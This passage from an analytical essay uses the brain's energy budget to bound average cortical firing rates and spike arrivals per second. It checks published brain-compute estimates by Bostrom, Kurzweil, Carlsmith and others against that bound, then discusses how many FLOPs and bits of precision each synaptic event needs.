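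*Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* instead concludes that energy per cortical neuron grows with the volume of the cortex raised to a power of 0.05 to 0.17, so a cortex 1,000 times larger would use 1.4 to 3.2 times as much energy per neuron. Herculano-Houzel objects that this result assumes neuron density declines as brains get larger, which isn't consistently true of primates. Her neuron counts are the better evidence, since the other calculation had to infer density from brain size.

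Direct figures for the cortex don't show human neurons using more power than rat neurons either. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* converts Herculano-Houzel's glucose data into 0.015 watts for rat cortex and 4.4 watts for human cortex. That is about 480 picowatts for each of the rat cortex's 31 million neurons and 280 picowatts for each of the human cortex's 16 billion.

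If a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's, and a human neuron has only about 58 percent of a rat neuron's power, the rodent budget's firing rate of 4 Hz would correspond to about 0.7 Hz in humans (4 × 0.58 ÷ 3.3). This assumes that the same share of energy goes to processes that don't depend on firing rate.

The opposite extreme is to drop the scaling. By Lennie's figures, a human cortical neuron gets about 3.0 × 10^9 ATP per second, and the revised rodent budget, with housekeeping included, comes to the same amount. A human neuron that used energy as a rodent neuron does could therefore fire at 4 Hz. If half its energy went to functions other than the sodium-potassium pump, as Lennie assumes, it could still fire at 2.4 Hz. But human pyramidal cells have longer dendrites than a rat's, and more membrane takes more energy to charge, so the true energy per spike probably lies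 between the scaled and unscaled values.

### Whether 17,500 synapses per neuron still stands

Human synapse counts are still uncertain. *More than MACs* (2025) gives a range of 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain. In *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency*, Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues (2026) use a figure of at least 30,000 synapses for a human pyramidal neuron in layers 2 and 3, near the surface of the cortex. They use it to estimate the energy use of a simulated brain network before and after sleep.

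Thirty thousand synapses per neuron is unlikely to be the average for the whole cortex. At Lennie's density of 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, it would mean 1.2 × 10^9 synapses in that volume, well above the 6 to 8 × 10^8 in the estimates he collected. Pyramidal neurons in these layers may have more synapses than most cortical neurons. At the low end, a total of 1.5 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex gives an average of 7,900 per neuron. Lennie's 17,500 is still usable as a middle value, but these counts give no particular reason to choose it over other values in the range.

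The assumed number of synapses per neuron matters less than it did. When carrying a spike takes less energy, synapses account for more of the total, so the firing rate is closer to inversely proportional to the number of synapses per neuron. With the lower spike energy and Lennie's other figures, 7,900 synapses per neuron gives a rate of 0.41 Hz and 6.1 × 10^13 arrivals per second in the cortex. With 30,000 synapses, the rate falls to 0.14 Hz, but arrivals rise only to 8.2 × 10^13 per second.

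Energy use per synapse provides a check that doesn't depend on the neuron count. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* gives 1.6 to 2.8 × 10^5 ATP per synapse per second in primate cortex. Lennie's figures give 1.7 × 10^5 (5.7 × 10^19 ATP per second ÷ 3.3 × 10^14 synapses), which is within that range. If each arriving spike uses 98,000 ATP, a synapse could receive at most 1.6 to 2.9 spikes per second, even with no fixed energy use.

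Tonielli and colleagues' power figure is harder to reconcile with Lennie's. They estimate that grey matter uses 3.09 watts, or 1.94 × 10^9 ATP per neuron per second, about a third less than Lennie's figure for the cortex. Half of 3.09 watts is 1.55, which is less than the 1.7 watts Lennie's budget assigns to resting potentials alone, so nothing would be left for spikes. If the lower power is right, at least one of Lennie's figures for fixed energy use must be too high.

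### The division with the revised inputs

In the table below, "cheaper spikes" means using a factor of 1.24 instead of 4 for the extra sodium. Except in the last row, the ATP per spike is the ATP used to carry the spike plus 163,000 ATP for each release, or 140,000 when only the pump's share of the energy is available. The ceiling is the brain's 10 watts, or 1.25 × 10^20 ATP per second, divided by the complete ATP per arrival.

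| Changes to Lennie's figures | Average firing rate (Hz) | Estimated arrivals per second, cortex | Ceiling on arrivals per second, whole brain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.16 | 5.3 × 10^13 | 0.9 × 10^15 |
| Cheaper spikes | 0.23 | 7.5 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| 7,900 synapses per neuron | 0.23 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 0.6 × 10^15 |
| 30,000 synapses per neuron | 0.11 | 6.5 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Signalling takes 80% of energy, including resting potentials | 0.53 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 0.9 × 10^15 |
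| Signalling takes 80%, all of it dependent on spikes | 1.0 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 0.9 × 10^15 |
| Cheaper spikes, 10,000 synapses per neuron, 2,500 releases per spike | 0.54 | 1.0 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^15 |
| Cheaper spikes, signalling takes 80%, including resting potentials | 0.73 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Cheaper spikes, signalling takes 80%, all of it dependent on spikes | 1.4 | 4.6 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
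| Revised rodent costs without scaling, 7,900 synapses per neuron | 2.4 | 3.6 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^15 |

Spikes that use less energy and fewer transmitter releases raise the ceiling. Fewer synapses lower it, because each arrival then accounts for a larger share of the spike's energy. Transmitter recycling that uses more energy would also lower it. The signalling share doesn't affect the ceiling, but it can raise the estimate more than sixfold.

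Changes in the number of synapses and the firing rate largely cancel. Going from 7,900 to 30,000 synapses per neuron is nearly a fourfold increase, but it halves the firing rate, so the number of spikes arriving at synapses per second less than doubles. If each spike uses less energy, the same change raises that number by only about a third.

The last row gives the highest ceiling, but it ignores the greater length of human dendrites. It also depends on the low synapse count. Spreading the rodent budget's 2,000 releases over 17,500 synapses would raise the ceiling to nearly 5 × 10^15, but 89 percent of arriving spikes would have to fail to trigger a release, more than even the 80 percent Quanta Magazine reports.

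The lower estimate of energy per spike has the most direct experimental support of all the changes, but it raises the limit by only 40 percent. The larger signalling share is less certain, mainly because budgets differ on whether to count the energy for maintaining resting potentials as signalling. Even so, Lennie's 5 × 10^13 arrivals per second now looks low for the cortex, and 1 to 5 × 10^14 is more plausible. With 17,500 synapses per neuron, that range corresponds to average firing rates of about 0.3 to 1.5 Hz.

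## Checking the ceiling against recorded firing rates

The revised energy budgets suggest that neurons in human cortex average about 0.3 to 1.5 spikes per second. Most averages from electrodes, which measure spikes directly, are higher. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* collects several averages from cats, macaques and rats. The mouse figure below is calculated from numbers in Levenstein and Okun's 2022 review, *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*.

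| Animal and region | Cells and conditions | Average (Hz) |
|---|---|---:|
| Anaesthetised cats, visual cortex | Visually responsive cells, white noise | 2.5 |
| Anaesthetised cats, visual cortex | Visually responsive cells, video of natural scenes | 4.0 |
| Unanaesthetised cats, visual cortex | An earlier study | 8.9 |
| Awake macaques, inferior temporal cortex | Visually responsive cells, blank screen | 14 |
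| Awake macaques, inferior temporal cortex | Visually responsive cells, video | 18 |
| Mice, barrel cortex | Single cells, recorded with a pipette beside each | 7.2 |
| Rats, cortex | Spontaneous activity, electrical and optical recordings | Below 0.1 |

Levenstein and Okun fitted a gamma distribution to the firing rates of the non-silent cells in the mouse barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. This distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of high values, and its mean is its shape parameter times its scale parameter, here 0.38 × 22.3 = 8.5 Hz. About 15 percent of the cells were silent, so the average over all cells is 0.85 × 8.5 = 7.2 Hz.

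Recordings from human cortex are less useful for this purpose. *The log-dynamic brain* (Buzsáki and Mizuseki, 2014) plots two distributions of firing rates, one from 236 neurons in the middle temporal gyrus of sleeping people and one from 917 neurons in several cortical areas of patients doing various tasks, but gives no average in hertz for either. A reviewer of *Human single-neuron activity is modulated by intracranial theta burst stimulation* notes that neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region, fired so rarely that only a handful entered the analysis. That fits a low average, but one region can't establish it for the whole cortex.

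The human distributions have the same shape as those from rats and monkeys. Average rates of individual cortical neurons span at least four orders of magnitude, with a great many slow cells and a few very fast ones, and the logarithms of the rates roughly follow a bell curve. The median neuron therefore fires far less often than the mean across the population, and only the mean matters for energy use. Yassin, Benedetti and colleagues (2010), in *An embedded subnetwork of highly active neurons in the neocortex*, report that a large proportion of cells fire less than once every ten seconds. The mean could still be several hertz if enough of the other cells are fast.

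### Why electrodes find the active cells

For decades, researchers usually recorded from the cortex by pushing a single metal electrode slowly through it until they picked up spikes. This method favours active cells, as Lennie argued. Levenstein and Okun point out that many neurons lie within range of the tip at any moment, so if fast-firing cells were common, the electrode would always be near one and researchers would not have to search.

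Choices made later in a study can add to the bias. Short recording sessions miss cells that fire once a minute, and some researchers discard cells that fire below a minimum rate. Some of the cat and macaque studies in the table deliberately included only visually responsive cells.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10 percent of neurons fire at 5 Hz and the rest at 0.05 Hz:

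- The true average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.545 Hz.
- An electrode that detects only the active cells gives 5 Hz, about nine times too high.
- An electrode that detects every active cell and one in nine of the quiet ones gives (5 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 2.5 Hz, still almost five times too high.

The firing rate of the quiet cells has little effect on the true average. Doubling it to 0.1 Hz raises the average only to 0.59 Hz, whereas doubling the share of active cells to 20 percent raises it to 1.04 Hz. To correct a recorded average, a researcher therefore mainly needs to know what fraction of the neurons the electrode missed.

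### How many neurons are silent

AI Impacts assumes that electrodes miss about 90 percent of neurons, based on a review by Shoham and colleagues. They found that the silent fraction varies widely between brain regions, but conservatively estimated it at 90 percent or more. Dividing the average recorded rates for cats and macaques by ten then gives roughly 0.3 to 1.8 Hz.

More recent evidence makes a tenfold correction look too large, at least as a general rule. In juxtacellular recording, the experimenter places a glass pipette beside one cell, which removes the bias toward fast-firing cells. O'Connor and colleagues recorded 106 mouse neurons this way, and only 14 fired less than once every 100 seconds. Levenstein and Okun, who use these data, conclude that most of the supposedly silent neurons fire slowly.

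Part of the disagreement is about what "silent" means. Discover Magazine's *Silent Neurons* discusses the researcher Ovsepian's claim that most of the brain's neurons don't fire. The evidence cited includes a finding that fewer than 10 percent of cells in rat auditory cortex respond to sounds. The magazine's writer was not convinced. A cell that doesn't respond to a tone may well fire at other times, and those spikes use energy too.

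Silicon probes, which have many recording sites and which researchers insert without searching for active cells, overstate the average firing rate less than single electrodes do. Judging from anatomy, a probe's range contains about twice as many neurons as researchers isolate. The probe also picks up spikes that software can't assign to a cell, typically 20 to 50 percent as many as it can assign. If the missing neurons produce all of these spikes, the true average rate is 60 to 75 percent of the recorded one (1.2 ÷ 2 to 1.5 ÷ 2), so the recorded average is too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

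The right correction for silent cells depends on the recording. It could be a factor of ten if the experimenters used the electrode to search for responsive cells, but the mouse figure of 7.2 Hz needs little or no correction. That figure has other weaknesses: the sample is small, a quarter of the cells produce most of the spikes, and the mice were using their whiskers to locate objects, which may have made this region more active than most.

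Barth and Poulet (2012), in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, found that spikes are much less frequent in the upper layers of sensory cortex than in the middle and deep ones. An average from one layer can therefore differ greatly from the average for the whole cortex, which may explain some of the gap between the rat and mouse figures.

### What the mouse figure implies for humans

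An average of 7.2 Hz sounds incompatible with the energy argument, but for a rodent it isn't. The revised rodent budget by Howarth and colleagues allows a check, using rat figures for the mouse:

1. At 4.47 × 10^8 ATP per spike, 7.2 Hz takes 3.2 × 10^9 ATP per neuron per second.
2. Resting potentials and housekeeping add 1.2 × 10^9, for a total of 4.4 × 10^9.
3. At 9.2 × 10^7 neurons per cubic centimetre, that is about 40 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute.

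Measured use in rat grey matter is 33 to 50 micromoles, so a rodent cortex can afford this rate.

A human neuron gets less energy than a rodent neuron and probably uses more per spike. The conversion that lowered the rodent budget's 4 Hz to about 0.7 Hz for humans lowers 7.2 Hz to 1.3 Hz (7.2 × 0.58 ÷ 3.3). With Lennie's 3.3 × 10^14 synapses, the human cortex would have about 4 × 10^14 spike arrivals per second. This is in the upper part of the range from the revised energy budgets and eight times Lennie's own estimate. The comparison is rough because it assumes that the share of energy used regardless of firing rate is the same in both species.

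### Which input would have to be wrong

Published average firing rates for the human brain range from 0.16 Hz to about 4 Hz. The cat and mouse recordings, taken at face value, would extend that range to nearly 10 Hz. The next table shows the share of the cortex's ATP each rate would use under three assumptions about the ATP used per spike: Lennie's figure, Lennie's figure adjusted for the lower sodium entry of mammalian spikes, and the revised rodent figure without scaling for larger human neurons.

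| Average rate (Hz) | At 2.4 × 10^9 ATP per spike | At 1.7 × 10^9 | At 4.5 × 10^8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.16 | 13% | 9% | 2% |
| 1 | 80% | 57% | 15% |
| 2 | 160% | 114% | 30% |
| 4 | 320% | 230% | 60% |
| 10 | 800% | 570% | 150% |

Each percentage is the firing rate × 1.9 × 10^10 neurons × the ATP used per spike, divided by the 5.7 × 10^19 ATP molecules that the cortex makes per second. Anything above 100 percent is impossible, and the real limit is lower because the cortex also uses ATP for processes that don't depend on the firing rate.

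Lennie's rate of 0.16 Hz fits easily within the fuel supply. For it to be right, though, the budgets in which signalling uses 70 to 80 percent of the cortex's energy would have to be wrong, or most of that share would have to go to maintaining resting potentials. The mouse figure would also have to be a poor guide to humans.

AI Impacts' best guess for the whole brain is 0.1 to 2 Hz. The bottom of that range needs no change to Lennie's inputs. At 2 Hz, a spike in the cortex could use at most 1.5 × 10^9 ATP, about 60 percent of Lennie's figure, even if all of the cortex's energy went to spikes. Lower sodium entry alone doesn't reduce the energy per spike that far, but combining it with fewer transmitter releases per spike does.

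The range depends partly on the energy argument, because one of its two lines of evidence is Lennie's estimate. The other is the set of animal recordings divided by ten. To get from the cortex to the whole brain, AI Impacts also assumes that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. It gives the cortex 80 percent of the brain's volume and 44 percent of its energy, so 0.16 Hz in the cortex becomes 0.8 × 0.16 ÷ 0.44 = 0.29 Hz overall. But the 80 percent comes from a cortical volume of 1,006 cubic centimetres, more than twice Lennie's 475, probably because it includes white matter. With Lennie's volume, the share is 38 percent and the result is 0.14 Hz. Neither version accounts for the energy the brain uses regardless of firing rate, so the calculation is weak evidence about firing rates outside the cortex.

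Quanta Magazine gives 4 Hz as the average firing rate of "our neurons", without naming a species or recording method. The original rodent budget assumed the same rate. For human cortex to sustain it, a spike could use no more than 7.5 × 10^8 ATP, less than a third of Lennie's figure, and considerably less after subtracting the energy cortex uses regardless of firing. An error in the fuel supply can't make up the difference, because the highest published glucose figure is only 50 percent above the one Lennie used. For 4 Hz to be sustainable, the scaling from rats to humans would have to be mostly wrong.

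Even then, the cortex would have fewer synaptic events than the 1.3 × 10^15 per second obtained by multiplying 4 Hz by Lennie's synapse count. A human spike is more likely to use as little energy as a rodent's if neurons have fewer synapses, and at 7,900 synapses per neuron the total is 6 × 10^14 per second.

An average firing rate of **10 Hz**, near the top of the recorded range, doesn't fit any of the energy budgets. A human spike would have to use less than 3 × 10^8 ATP, which is below even the rodent figure. Even at the highest published rate of glucose use, spikes at the rodent figure could reach 10 Hz only by using all of the cortex's ATP. The macaque averages of 14 to 18 Hz exceed the budgets by even more. The energy argument is stronger evidence here than the recordings, which most likely came from unusually active cells.

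Lennie's 0.16 Hz looks too low given the recordings, but they rule out few other averages below about 2 Hz. An average near 1 Hz conflicts with the fewest inputs. It fits the converted mouse figure and the larger signalling share, and it doesn't require changing Lennie's energy per spike.

### Average and peak rates

The energy ceiling applies to the average firing rate, so one neuron can briefly fire much faster. After a spike, a neuron can't fire again for 1 to 2 milliseconds, and for the next few milliseconds it needs a stronger stimulus than usual. AI Impacts infers a maximum of 250 to 1,000 Hz, and Quanta Magazine gives 500 Hz. If 90 percent of neurons rarely fire and the rest fire at 1,000 Hz, the average is about 100 Hz. The energy ceiling is far lower, at 1.2 Hz with Lennie's figures and 6.7 Hz with unscaled rodent spikes.

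The brain uses energy for each spike, so a burst uses about as much energy as the same number of spikes spread over a minute. Some cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fire bursts with gaps of about 5 milliseconds, a momentary rate of 200 Hz. If cortical neurons did the same, a five-spike burst would use up one neuron's energy allowance for 5 seconds if that allowance supports an average of 1 Hz, or for 31 seconds if it supports 0.16 Hz.

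Longer activity has to use energy that other neurons leave unused, as in Lennie's limit on strong signals. With an average of 1 Hz, if 1 percent of cortical neurons fired at 100 Hz, the rest could not fire at all. Buzsáki and Mizuseki report that neurons with high firing rates during sleep generally have high rates during waking and in unfamiliar surroundings too, so the same fast minority keeps using much of the energy that slow neurons leave unused.

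## Auditing published estimates of brain compute

Most published estimates of brain compute start by multiplying the number of synapses by an average firing rate, and most of the rates are well above the 1 Hz or so that human cortex probably has the energy to sustain. We can test an estimate by taking the number of spike arrivals per second it implies, before they are converted into arithmetic operations, and multiplying it by 11 femtojoules, the energy per arrival from Lennie's budget. The result is the power the brain would need. If it is far above the 10 watts that the whole brain gets as ATP, the count is too high.

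Two of the estimates below come from their original papers. One is the count of synapses and impulses that Merkle set beside his own energy calculation. The other is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which is about when computers would have enough raw power to match a human intellect. The rest come from Carlsmith's literature review, which quotes Mead (1990), the nanotechnology researcher Freitas (1996), the inventor Kurzweil (1999), the circuit designer Sarpeshkar (2010), Martins and colleagues (2012) and the physicist Tegmark (2017).

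Tegmark, for example, multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and one firing per second, which gives 10^15 spike arrivals per second. At 1.1 × 10^-14 joules each, these would need 11 watts.

| Estimate | Inputs | Arrivals per second | Watts at 11 femtojoules | Watts at a third of that |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Freitas | 10^10 neurons × 10^3 synapses × 10 Hz | 10^14 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Tegmark | 10^11 neurons × 10^4 synapses × 1 Hz | 10^15 | 11 | 3.7 |
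| Sarpeshkar | 2.4 × 10^14 synapses × 5 Hz | 1.2 × 10^15 | 13 | 4.4 |
| Martins and colleagues | Separate figures for each type of neuron and region | 4.3 × 10^15 | 47 | 16 |
| Merkle's count | 10^15 synapses × 10 Hz | 10^16 | 110 | 37 |
| Mead, as stated | 10^16 synapses × 10 Hz | 10^16 | 110 | 37 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 synapses × 200 per second | 2 × 10^16 | 220 | 73 |
| Bostrom | 10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 Hz | 5 × 10^16 | 550 | 180 |

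Even if all 10 watts were available for arrivals, only Freitas's estimate would be well within the budget. Tegmark's and Sarpeshkar's exceed it by 10 and 30 percent, which is less than the uncertainty in the energy per arrival. If we assume the lower sodium entry of mammalian spikes, an arrival uses 7.8 femtojoules, and these two estimates need 7.8 and 9.4 watts. Both are then within the budget, though Sarpeshkar's leaves only 0.6 watts for everything else the brain does.

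The last column assumes 3.7 femtojoules, or about 46,000 ATP, per arrival. This is lower than the figure from any of the revised energy budgets, except in the extreme case where unscaled rodent spikes each reach 17,500 synapses. Tegmark's and Sarpeshkar's estimates now fall well within the energy limit, but the other five still exceed it.

The estimate by Martins and colleagues comes closest to fitting the 10-watt budget. They give an uncertainty of 20 percent either way, but even the bottom of their range would need 13 watts at the lower energy. Their central figure fits only in the extreme case of 2 femtojoules per arrival, where it would use nearly 9 watts.

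The four highest counts exceed the brain's energy budget at any plausible energy per arrival. For 10^16 arrivals per second to fit into 10 watts, each could use only 1 femtojoule, or 12,500 ATP. By Lennie's estimate, releasing and recycling transmitter uses almost that much, which leaves little for the current in the receiving neuron. At Bostrom's count, each arrival could use only 2,500 ATP. A single release and its effects use about 163,000 ATP, so even if spikes used no energy travelling along axons, only 1 arrival in 65 could trigger a release.

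### Where the high counts come from

Merkle could have used his own energy figures to reject his count of 10^16 operations per second. At his 5 femtojoules per operation, that rate would need 50 watts, which is five times the power he allowed for useful computation and twice what he allowed for the whole brain. But he described his energy-based limit of 2 × 10^15 operations per second as "only slightly smaller" than the count, and kept 10^16 as the top of his range.

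Mead's row uses his stated total. The 10^17 that his inputs actually give would need 1,100 watts.

Kurzweil's count of 10^14 synapses is at the low end of the usual range, so the whole excess comes from the rate. Carlsmith also quotes a 2005 version in which Kurzweil gives a neuron a "reset time" of five milliseconds, or 200 resets per second, the same rate as in 1999. That rate looks like a limit on how fast a connection can work, but Kurzweil applies it to all connections at once. At an average of 1 Hz, the same synapses would need 1.1 watts.

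Bostrom's estimate should be judged less harshly because he offers it as an upper bound. He writes that the true value can't be much higher but might be much lower, and adds in a note that several of his inputs look too high. He expects a lower value because the brain seems highly redundant, with large pools of neurons firing together so that their signal stands out from the noise. The brain's energy budget is a separate and firmer reason to expect a lower value, since it limits the number of spikes arriving at synapses whether or not they are redundant.

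The high rate also affects his estimate of the brain's operations per second and his dates for when supercomputers would reach it. He assumes that each signal carries 5 bits and counts each bit as an operation, which gives 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, rounded to 10^17. He calculates that supercomputers would reach 10^17 in 2015 if computing power doubled every 12 months, or in 2024 if it doubled every 18. Replacing his 5 × 10^16 arrivals per second with the ceiling of 9 × 10^14 lowers the requirement 56-fold, or by 5.8 doublings, which would make his dates about six and nine years earlier, respectively.

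He also argues that speed, rather than memory, would be the bottleneck in simulating a brain neuron by neuron. Computers of the time had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. By that standard, a synapse that stores one byte and handles 100 signals per second needs far more speed than memory. But at Lennie's 0.16 Hz, the same synapse would handle 0.8 bits per second, so it would need about as much memory as speed. Even at 1 Hz, it would need only five times as much speed as memory.

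### Passing for the wrong reasons

Freitas's estimate fits within the energy budget, but his inputs don't look right. He assumes ten billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10^13 synapses, a tenth of the lowest figure in common use. His firing rate of 10 Hz is about ten times too high. The two errors cancel, so he gets the same 10^14 synaptic operations per second as 10^14 synapses would produce at 1 Hz.

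His inputs are also more expensive than the table suggests. The 11 femtojoules assumes that each spike's trip along the axon serves 17,500 synapses, and Freitas has only 1,000 to share it. Charging for spikes and synapses separately, with Lennie's figures, gives:

1. 10^10 neurons × 10 Hz = 10^11 spikes per second. Carrying each one takes 9.2 × 10^8 ATP, or 7.4 × 10^-11 joules, for a total of 7.4 watts.
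2. The 10^14 arrivals use another 82,000 ATP each at the synapse, or 6.6 × 10^-15 joules, for a total of 0.7 watts.
3. Together that is about 8 watts, instead of 1.1.

A neuron with so few synapses would probably have a shorter axon, and mammalian spikes use less energy than Lennie thought, so 8 watts is too high. Updating only the energy per spike lowers the total to about 3 watts. Freitas's estimate still fits within the brain's energy budget, but a low count of spike arrivals isn't enough to show that an estimate does.

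Carlsmith also quotes an estimate by the mathematician John von Neumann (1958) of about 10^11 bits per second, far below anything in the table. Von Neumann supposed that each of 10^10 nerve cells takes in about 14 distinct impressions per second, each worth one bit. If each impression took one spike, the brain would produce 1.4 × 10^11 spikes per second, which would need 27 watts at Lennie's 1.9 × 10^-10 joules per complete spike. So even this estimate may depend on more activity than the brain's energy supply can support.

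In 1997 Sarpeshkar gave 2.4 × 10^14 as the number of synapses in the cortex, but in 2010 he used the same number for the connections among all the brain's neurons. If those synapses are all in the cortex, his 2010 estimate requires 13 watts, about three times the cortex's ATP supply of 4.5 watts. At a third of the energy per arrival, it would need 4.4 watts, which is almost the entire supply. His 1997 estimate, which uses 7.5 Hz instead of 5 Hz, would need 20 watts, or nearly 7 watts at the lower energy per arrival.

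### How Carlsmith uses the energy argument

Carlsmith uses energy to choose an average firing rate, rather than dividing the brain's power by the energy per operation. The experts he consulted tended to assume averages of 1 to 10 Hz. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used 1 Hz, and Konrad Kording suggested roughly 10. Recordings from living brains mostly fall between 0.01 and 10 Hz. Carlsmith gives the most weight to Lennie's metabolic estimates and settles on 0.1 to 1 Hz. Multiplying that rate by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second.

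This is a much better starting point than most of the estimates he reviews. He thinks many of them assume rates that are too high, often in the range of 100 Hz. Among those in the table, only Kurzweil and Bostrom use rates that high. The others that state a rate use 1 to 10 Hz, so the more common error is smaller.

His top value equals Tegmark's count and needs the same 11 watts, so it is at the ceiling and too high to be a likely rate. He also allows that an average of about 10 Hz "seems more possible" than 100, provided Lennie is wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and says this would raise his high-end figures tenfold. That would mean 10^16 arrivals per second and 110 watts, the same figures at which Merkle's count fails. An average of 10 Hz comes near the budget only at the bottom of his synapse range, where 10^14 synapses would need about 11 watts.

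The bottom of Carlsmith's range implies too little energy use. Its 10^13 arrivals per second would use 0.11 watts, about 1 percent of the brain's ATP. Lennie's estimate for the cortex alone is five times higher, and the revised budgets put the cortex at 1 to 5 × 10^14. Budgets based on brain scans assign far more than 1 percent of the brain's energy to signalling, although Carlsmith writes that he wouldn't be very surprised by an average firing rate below 0.1 Hz. If the energy evidence deserves the weight he gives it, it should raise the low end of his range as well as limit the high end. It would better support a range of about 5 × 10^13 to 10^15.

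Narrowing the range for the number of arrivals would narrow his final answer, which is that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough to match what the brain does. Two of those four orders of magnitude come from the number of arrivals, and the other two come from the FLOPs he assigns to each arrival.

### What a failed audit leaves open

An estimate that fails the energy check assumes too many events, unless it counts something other than spike arrivals. Its final compute figure may still be about right, because that figure also depends on how much arithmetic each event needs. For example, Bostrom's estimate of 10^17 operations per second matches the top of Carlsmith's range, but Carlsmith reaches that figure with one-fiftieth as many spike arrivals and more arithmetic per arrival.

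AI Impacts reaches a similar estimate by a different method. As Carlsmith describes it, the group treated the brain as a network and each spike arrival as a step from one point to the next, which gave 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 steps per second. These steps need only 0.2 to 7 watts, which fits within the brain's energy budget. The group then compared supercomputers on a benchmark that measures the same kind of step and found that they manage roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every step per second. Applying that ratio to the brain gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. It is doubtful that the ratio applies to brains, but the energy budget can't settle that question.

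Sometimes an estimate that fails the energy check is a reasonable count of something other than the brain's synaptic operations. In a note, Bostrom explains that his 100 Hz corresponds to a simulation with a time resolution of 10 milliseconds. A clock-driven model, which updates every part at each time-step whether or not a spike has arrived, would update his 5 × 10^14 synapses 100 times per second, for a total of 5 × 10^16 updates per second. The computer supplies the energy for those updates, so the brain's 10 watts don't limit their number.

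Correcting the number of spikes arriving at synapses changes an estimate little if that number is already near the energy ceiling. Sarpeshkar's final figure is at least 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and reducing his arrivals to 9 × 10^14 per second would only lower it to 4.5 × 10^16. The figure is large mainly because he assigns many FLOPs to each arrival, including 40 for the response at the synapse, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*.

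Some estimates don't count spikes arriving at synapses. Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, which Bostrom sets beside his own figure, starts from the computing needed to find edges in an image as the retina does, and scales up to the brain. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Thagard (2002) of 10^21 calculations per second, based on interactions between proteins. The brain makes about 1.25 × 10^20 ATP per second, or one for every eight of these calculations. This ratio doesn't rule out the estimate, because proteins can bind and change shape without using ATP. Without a known energy per interaction, we can't calculate how much energy the estimate implies.

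## How many FLOPs to assign to one synaptic event

The energy ceiling of roughly 10^14 to 10^15 arrivals per second limits the number of events but doesn't determine how many FLOPs to assign to each one. Most of the energy an arrival uses goes to pumping ions, while a computer imitating the neuron only has to reproduce the change in its voltage. The number of FLOPs per arrival therefore has to be estimated another way, and proposed figures range from a small fraction of a FLOP to about 1,000.

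### One addition, or a multiplication and an addition

A spike is all-or-nothing, so its size carries no information. In the simplest model, each synapse has a weight, the amount by which an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. If the neuron is at −60.0 millivolts and the weight is 0.2 millivolts, simulating the spike's effect takes one addition, −60.0 + 0.2 = −59.8, which is one FLOP. Carlsmith credits this model to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and uses it for his low estimate.

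A program that acts only when a spike arrives doesn't need to multiply by the synaptic weight, although some estimates treat the arrival as such a multiplication. A spike can only stand for 1 and its absence for 0, so multiplying would either leave the weight unchanged or give zero.

The case for two FLOPs comes from artificial neural networks, where a unit's input can take many values. The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds the result to a running total, an operation called a multiply-accumulate. Researchers often compare such an input to a neuron's spike rate. But Carlsmith notes that a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so two FLOPs may cover several synaptic events.

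This saves more when the neuron fires more often. A neuron sending one of Lennie's strong signals fires 10 times in 200 milliseconds, so two FLOPs replace ten additions, which works out to 0.2 FLOPs per arrival. A neuron that fires at random at an average of 1 Hz rarely has more than one spike in a 200-millisecond window, so a program that skips empty windows would use about 1.8 FLOPs per arrival. Since a minority of neurons produces most spikes, the overall figure is probably between these two.

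Freitas assigned each arrival only 1/64 of a FLOP. He counted each of his 10^14 arrivals per second as one bit and divided by the 64 bits in a supercomputer's word, which gives 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Packing 64 arrivals into one word leaves one bit for each arrival and none for the synaptic weights.

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives a better reason for a low factor. Many neurons and synapses may exist mainly to help the brain learn. Once it has learnt something, a much smaller computation might approximate the result.

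### How precise the arithmetic has to be

Standard FLOPs use 32-bit numbers and half-precision ones use 16. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for a synapse.

The most direct evidence comes from the sizes of synapses. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron microscopy to reconstruct a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus. They measured 287 dendritic spines, the small bulges on dendrites where many synapses form. The volume of a spine's head is a good indicator of the synapse's strength.

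Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have had the same history of activity, so learning should have given them the same strength, and any difference shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. The team found 10 such pairs and added 7 from two other animals. Spine sizes within a pair typically varied by only 8.3 percent of the average size, while sizes across all the spines varied 60-fold. That range holds about 26 distinguishable sizes if an ideal observer can tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time. Storing one of 26 values takes 4.7 bits (log2 26). With a stricter threshold of 76 percent, the range holds 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

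Bartol and colleagues present 4.7 bits as a minimum, but most other estimates are lower:

- Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted the same spines into non-overlapping size classes. They found 24 sizes and 4.1 to 4.59 bits.
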